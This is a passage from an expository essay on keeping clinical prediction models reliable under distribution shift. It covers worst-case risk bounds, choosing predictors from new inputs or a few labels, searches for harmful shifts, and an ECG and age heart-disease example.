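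### Bounding the risk when the diagram leaves it open

When no stable relation exists, or the stable one predicts poorly, it is useful to know how badly an unstable predictor could do. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, compute the largest risk a predictor could have in any new population compatible with the training data and the diagram.

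For discrete variables, the method sorts patients into types. If a treatment might affect death, there are four types: patients who die either way, survive either way, die only if treated, or die only if untreated. The training data limit how common each type can be, and the diagram determines which of these proportions also hold in the new population. The computation then searches for the allowed proportions that maximize the predictor's risk. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is tight, meaning that no better one follows from the same data and assumptions.

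The error bounds for the sepsis flag example can be calculated by hand. At the first hospital, 38% of patients die, so predicting survival for everyone is wrong for 38% of patients. Predicting death for flagged patients and survival for the rest is wrong for 26%. Suppose the flag does not affect death and only the way the hospital sets the flag may change. Predicting survival for everyone will still be wrong for 38%, but the predictor that uses the flag could be wrong for up to 100%, because neither the data nor the diagram rules out a hospital where the flag marks exactly the patients who will survive.

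Suppose instead that the proportion of patients with sepsis changes. The flag predictor is wrong for 26% of patients at any rate of sepsis, while predicting survival for everyone is wrong for 62% at the second hospital. But this calculation, like the earlier reweighting, needs information about sepsis that the hospitals did not record. In these diagrams, a change in a hidden confounder counts as a change in the equation of every variable it affects, so the user would have to mark both the flag and death, and the bound would be 100% for either predictor. The method therefore provides little information about the kind of shift that most favors the correlational predictor, unless other recorded variables limit what can happen.

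In another, larger example from the paper, ten recorded causes and one hidden cause determine a yes-or-no outcome. A proxy nearly always equals the hidden cause in the training data. A test result equals the outcome 90% of the time and the proxy otherwise. The equations for the recorded causes and the proxy may change.

| Inputs used | Error in first training population | Error in second | Error in one new population |
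|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded causes and proxy | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Recorded causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Test result only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The test result is an effect of the outcome, so a causal predictor would not use it. Yet it is the safest input here, because it matches the outcome 90% of the time whatever happens to the proxy.

For problems with many variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to search for the worst population. In this example, the search estimated the worst-case error at 90% for the predictor with the proxy and 5% for the test result. The true worst cases are 100% and 10%, in a population where the proxy always differs from both the hidden cause and the outcome. The search found a dangerous shift but underestimated the largest possible error, which matters if a hospital treats the estimate as a guarantee.

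### What the new inputs can show

A hospital can compare its own patients' inputs with the training data without waiting for outcomes. For the prediction a + bX, the risk in the new population is

```
risk = Var(Y) + b² Var(X) - 2b Cov(X, Y)
       + (mean of Y - a - b × mean of X)²
```

The new inputs provide the mean and variance of X. Var(Y) is the same for every predictor, so it doesn't affect the choice. Measuring the mean of Y and its covariance with X requires outcomes, so inputs alone are enough to choose a predictor only if these two quantities can be inferred from them.

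Zuo and Wang give conditions under which the means, variances and covariances of the inputs determine which linear predictor is best. They consider linear structural causal models where environments shift the means of variables or add noise to them, and the equation for the outcome Y stays the same. The first condition is that any two sets of mean shifts that change the average inputs in the same way also change the average outcome in the same way. The second is that any two sets of added noise that change the variances and covariances of the inputs in the same way also have the same effect on the covariances between inputs and outcome.

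Only a shift in an unobserved cause of Y can break these conditions. Unlike a shift in a recorded input, which can be seen directly, a shift in an unobserved cause can be seen only through the inputs it affects, where it can be mistaken for a different change.

Zuo and Wang's running example, with Y = X + H + noise and Z = H − X + noise, shows how this happens. Adding noise of variance 4 to either the hidden confounder H or the proxy Z raises the variance of Z from 3 to 7, while the variance of X stays at 1 and the covariance of X and Z stays at −1. All the variables are normal, so the two shifts produce the same input distribution.

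| Where the noise enters | Risk with X only | Risk with X and Z | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder H | 6 | 2.5 | Keep the proxy |
| Proxy Z | 2 | 2.5 | Drop the proxy |

No rule based on the inputs can choose correctly in both cases, however many patients the data include. In Zuo and Wang's simulations of such pairs, the error of their adaptive selection method was between the errors of the two fixed regressions. The contextual predictor has the same problem.

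The inputs are still useful for the decision. Keeping the proxy has a risk of 2.5 in both cases, because H and the noise in Z enter that predictor's error with equal weight. Dropping it raises the risk by 3.5 if the noise was in H and lowers it by 0.5 if the noise was in Z. Keeping the proxy therefore has the lower expected risk if the probability that H has changed is above one in eight. The training weight of 0.5 on Z also minimizes the worst-case risk across the two cases, since any other weight has a risk above 2.5 in one of them.

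A second proxy could distinguish the two cases. Suppose the hospital also records Z2 = H + noise. The covariance of Z and Z2 equals the variance of H, so it rises from 1 to 5 if the noise entered H and stays at 1 if it entered Z. This works only if the same disturbance cannot affect both proxies. One fault could easily affect two fields in the same computer system, but it probably would not affect both a blood test and a questionnaire.

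Before relying on the inputs, a modeler can list the plausible shifts, work out how each would change the inputs, and check whether any two would change them in similar ways but favor different predictors. Some shifts, such as the reversed link in the numerical model, do not change the inputs at all.

### A few labeled outcomes

Outcomes from the new population can resolve uncertainty that remains after examining its inputs. They may be available within days for pneumonia, but three-year survival takes three years to observe. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many of these outcomes are needed to choose among linear predictors trained on different sets of inputs, where causal knowledge determines which predictors are considered.

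The procedure splits the labeled patients into two halves. It fits a new regression to the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidate is left, it returns the new regression. Otherwise it uses the second half to form a weighted average of the remaining candidates, discards those far from the average, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

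With ample training data, the risk of the result exceeds that of the best linear predictor for the new population by at most the smaller of two amounts. One is the usual error of a regression fitted to the new labels alone, which is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of labels, n. The other is the best candidate's excess risk plus an error for confusing it with others. This last error disappears if the best candidate is nearly as good as the best linear predictor and the gap in risk to every other candidate is at least of order

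```
log(number of candidates) / n
```

Going from 2 candidates to all 512 subsets of nine inputs multiplies the required number of labels by nine, so even vague causal knowledge that leaves a long list of candidates is of some use. The result holds only with a minimum number of labels, which grows slightly faster than the number of inputs but does not depend on the accuracy wanted from the final predictor.

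Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two candidates that holds even with unlimited training data. If n is below a constant divided by the gap, then for every method there are populations where, with some fixed probability, its excess risk is at least one eighth of the gap. In those populations, a method that must pick one of the two candidates has a fixed chance of picking the worse one. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary with more than two candidates.

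In the numerical model, the risks of the causal predictor and least squares differ by 2.22 when X shifts by 3, and by 0.37 when it shifts by 2.2. If the number of labels needed to choose between them is inversely proportional to this gap, choosing at 2.2 takes about six times as many labels as at 3. However, the wrong choice at 2.2 increases the risk by only a sixth as much.

The six-to-one ratio is optimistic for this model, because neither predictor is close to the best linear one, which has risk 3. If the hospital compares the two predictors' average squared errors, a normal approximation suggests it needs roughly 40 labels at a shift of 3, and 870 at a shift of 2.2, to pick the better one with 95% probability. But with one input, the hospital would do better to fit a new regression. Six labels are enough to bring the regression's expected risk below the causal predictor's 5, and ten bring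 it to about 3.8.

Fitting a new regression takes many labels when there are many inputs. For the 590 columns of the census data, the same formula for normally distributed inputs shows that about 6,500 labels are needed to come within 10% of the best linear risk. Choosing among existing models is most useful when a hospital has too few labels to retrain but enough to reject a bad model.

Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of skin cancer whose inputs are two causes and two symptoms. In the new population, the causes and one symptom shift by t, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. A regression on the causes alone has risk 1, and adding the stable symptom lowers it to 0.5. Using all four inputs gives a risk of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three when t is below about 1.22. With four labels, their procedure did well for small and large shifts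 but could not reliably reject the bad candidates at medium shifts. With eight labels, the error at medium shifts was markedly smaller.

The procedure was also tested on real measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with known physics. Some of the tunnel's variables were left out of the data and acted as hidden confounders. In a new setting that changed the measurements strongly, a model trained on the pooled data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labels, and with more labels it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error. In a second test, which predicted brightness from photographs of the tunnel, picking the lowest-error candidate did worse than retraining on the new labels, but the new procedure did not.

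Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs for the gene expression data, which are heavily confounded. Kostin and colleagues therefore had no causal knowledge to narrow the candidates and had to start from all 512 subsets. In all these tests, they set the procedure's thresholds by a rule of thumb that worked well but may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Searching for the shift that hurts most

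Even with no data from the new population, a modeler can look for the plausible shift that would do a fitted model the most harm. In the numerical model, let the new inputs be X = t + kH + noise, so that t moves X and k changes its link with H. The least-squares risk is then

```
risk = 1.44 + 0.44t² + (2 - 0.67k)²
```

Suppose staff think t could be anywhere from −2 to 2, and k anywhere from 0 to its training value of 1. The table gives the largest risk when only t can change, when only k can change (with t at 0), and when both can change.

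| Predictor | Training risk | Only t changes | Only k changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.67 | 5 | 5.44 | 7.22 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 5.08 | 5.41 |
| Causal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Testing one change at a time would make least squares look only slightly riskier than the causal predictor. The combined search finds a much worse case for least squares, where t is 2 and there is no link. The combined search also makes anchor regression look like an attractive compromise, since its worst risk is only 0.41 above the causal predictor's and its training risk is 0.90 lower.

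Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, developed a way to use real data to search for the shift that would most increase a model's error. The user chooses which recorded variables might be generated differently, describes the change with a few parameters, and limits the size of those parameters. Reweighting the training cases then estimates the model's error after a particular change. These estimates become erratic when the weights are very unequal, and searching over them directly is difficult. For small shifts, the researchers therefore approximate the error by a quadratic function of the parameters, whose maximum is much easier to find.

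Reweighting requires a record of the variables whose relation changes, so it cannot directly simulate a new link with a confounder missing from the data. But the training data often include a variable that the deployed model will not have. If the heart failure studies recorded age but the new hospital's system cannot supply it, the modeler can reweight the training patients so that blood pressure no longer rises with age, and then test a model that does not use age. If a confounder was never recorded, the modeler has to assume the strength of its links, as in the table above.

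The search by Jalaldoust and colleagues can also serve as a stress test. They applied it to colored handwritten digits and marked the color mechanism as likely to change. Color matched the label for 90% of images in one training population and 80% in the other. In the worst population they found, ERM misclassified about 95% of images, Group DRO 90% and IRM 65%. A model trained on gray images misclassified 25%.

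The search also helped train a better model. It first generated a population in which color almost perfectly predicted the label, and a classifier trained on that population relied on color. The next search reversed the colors, which made that classifier wrong nearly every time. A classifier trained on both populations did not use color and had a worst-case error of about 25%, the best achievable. This result shows the value of knowing that color was the unstable feature, but it is not a fair comparison with IRM or Group DRO, which were not given that information.

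### From a diagram to a predictor: diagnosing heart disease

In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) consider a model that diagnoses heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Many published models use only the ECG, even when the patient's age is available. Blaas and colleagues ask what to do if the new patients are older than those the model was trained on.

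Heart disease changes the ECG, and age affects both, so age is a hidden confounder in a model that omits it. The causal predictor is of no use for detecting heart disease from an ECG, because it would ignore the ECG, which is an effect of the disease. The realistic choice is between correlational predictors with and without age.

If age is a cause of heart disease and only the mix of ages changes, the diagram supports including age as a predictor. The probability of disease given both the ECG and age then stays the same in the new population, while the probability given the ECG alone generally changes. In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, a covariate like age was present in 40% of training cases and reversed the meaning of the signal. A predictor that omitted this covariate did worse than guessing once more than 80% of the new cases had it, while one that included it stayed as accurate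 as a predictor fitted to the new population.

The diagram would be different if researchers had recruited the healthy people in the training data at a university and the sick ones on a hospital ward. Age would then be related to disease partly because of the recruiting, which could change in a new study. Blaas and colleagues model this case with an unrecorded factor that affects both age and disease. The relation between age and disease varies, while the overall disease rate stays the same. Neither predictor is reliable in this case, and including age can make predictions worse.

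A modest amount of data can distinguish these diagrams. If age causes the disease and only the mix of ages has changed, the disease rate within each age group should be the same in both populations. Checking this requires the ages and diagnoses of some new patients, but not their ECGs. Without these data, a cardiologist may still know whether the rates should match.

Blaas and colleagues applied these steps to a public collection of 21,837 ECGs. They raised the proportion of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%, and confirmed that disease rates within age groups stayed about the same. This was bound to be true because they created the shift by resampling patients according to age, but the check could fail at a real hospital. As the test patients got older, both predictors became less accurate on almost every measure. Including age helped slightly for some diagnoses,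 such as heart attacks, and did not reduce the models' ability to rank patients by risk.

The benefit may have been small partly because the ECG already contains much of the information that age provides. A model could predict 64% of the variance in age from the ECG alone, so leaving age out did not hide it completely. Blaas and colleagues suggest that the disease may also affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects the disease.

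For this task, I would include age whenever the disease rates within age groups match, since doing so has little downside and protects against a shift that is easy to foresee. If the new hospital's device cannot record age, the ECG-only model is still much better than the causal predictor. The hospital probably knows the age distribution of its patients, so it can reweight the training data to match that distribution before fitting the model.
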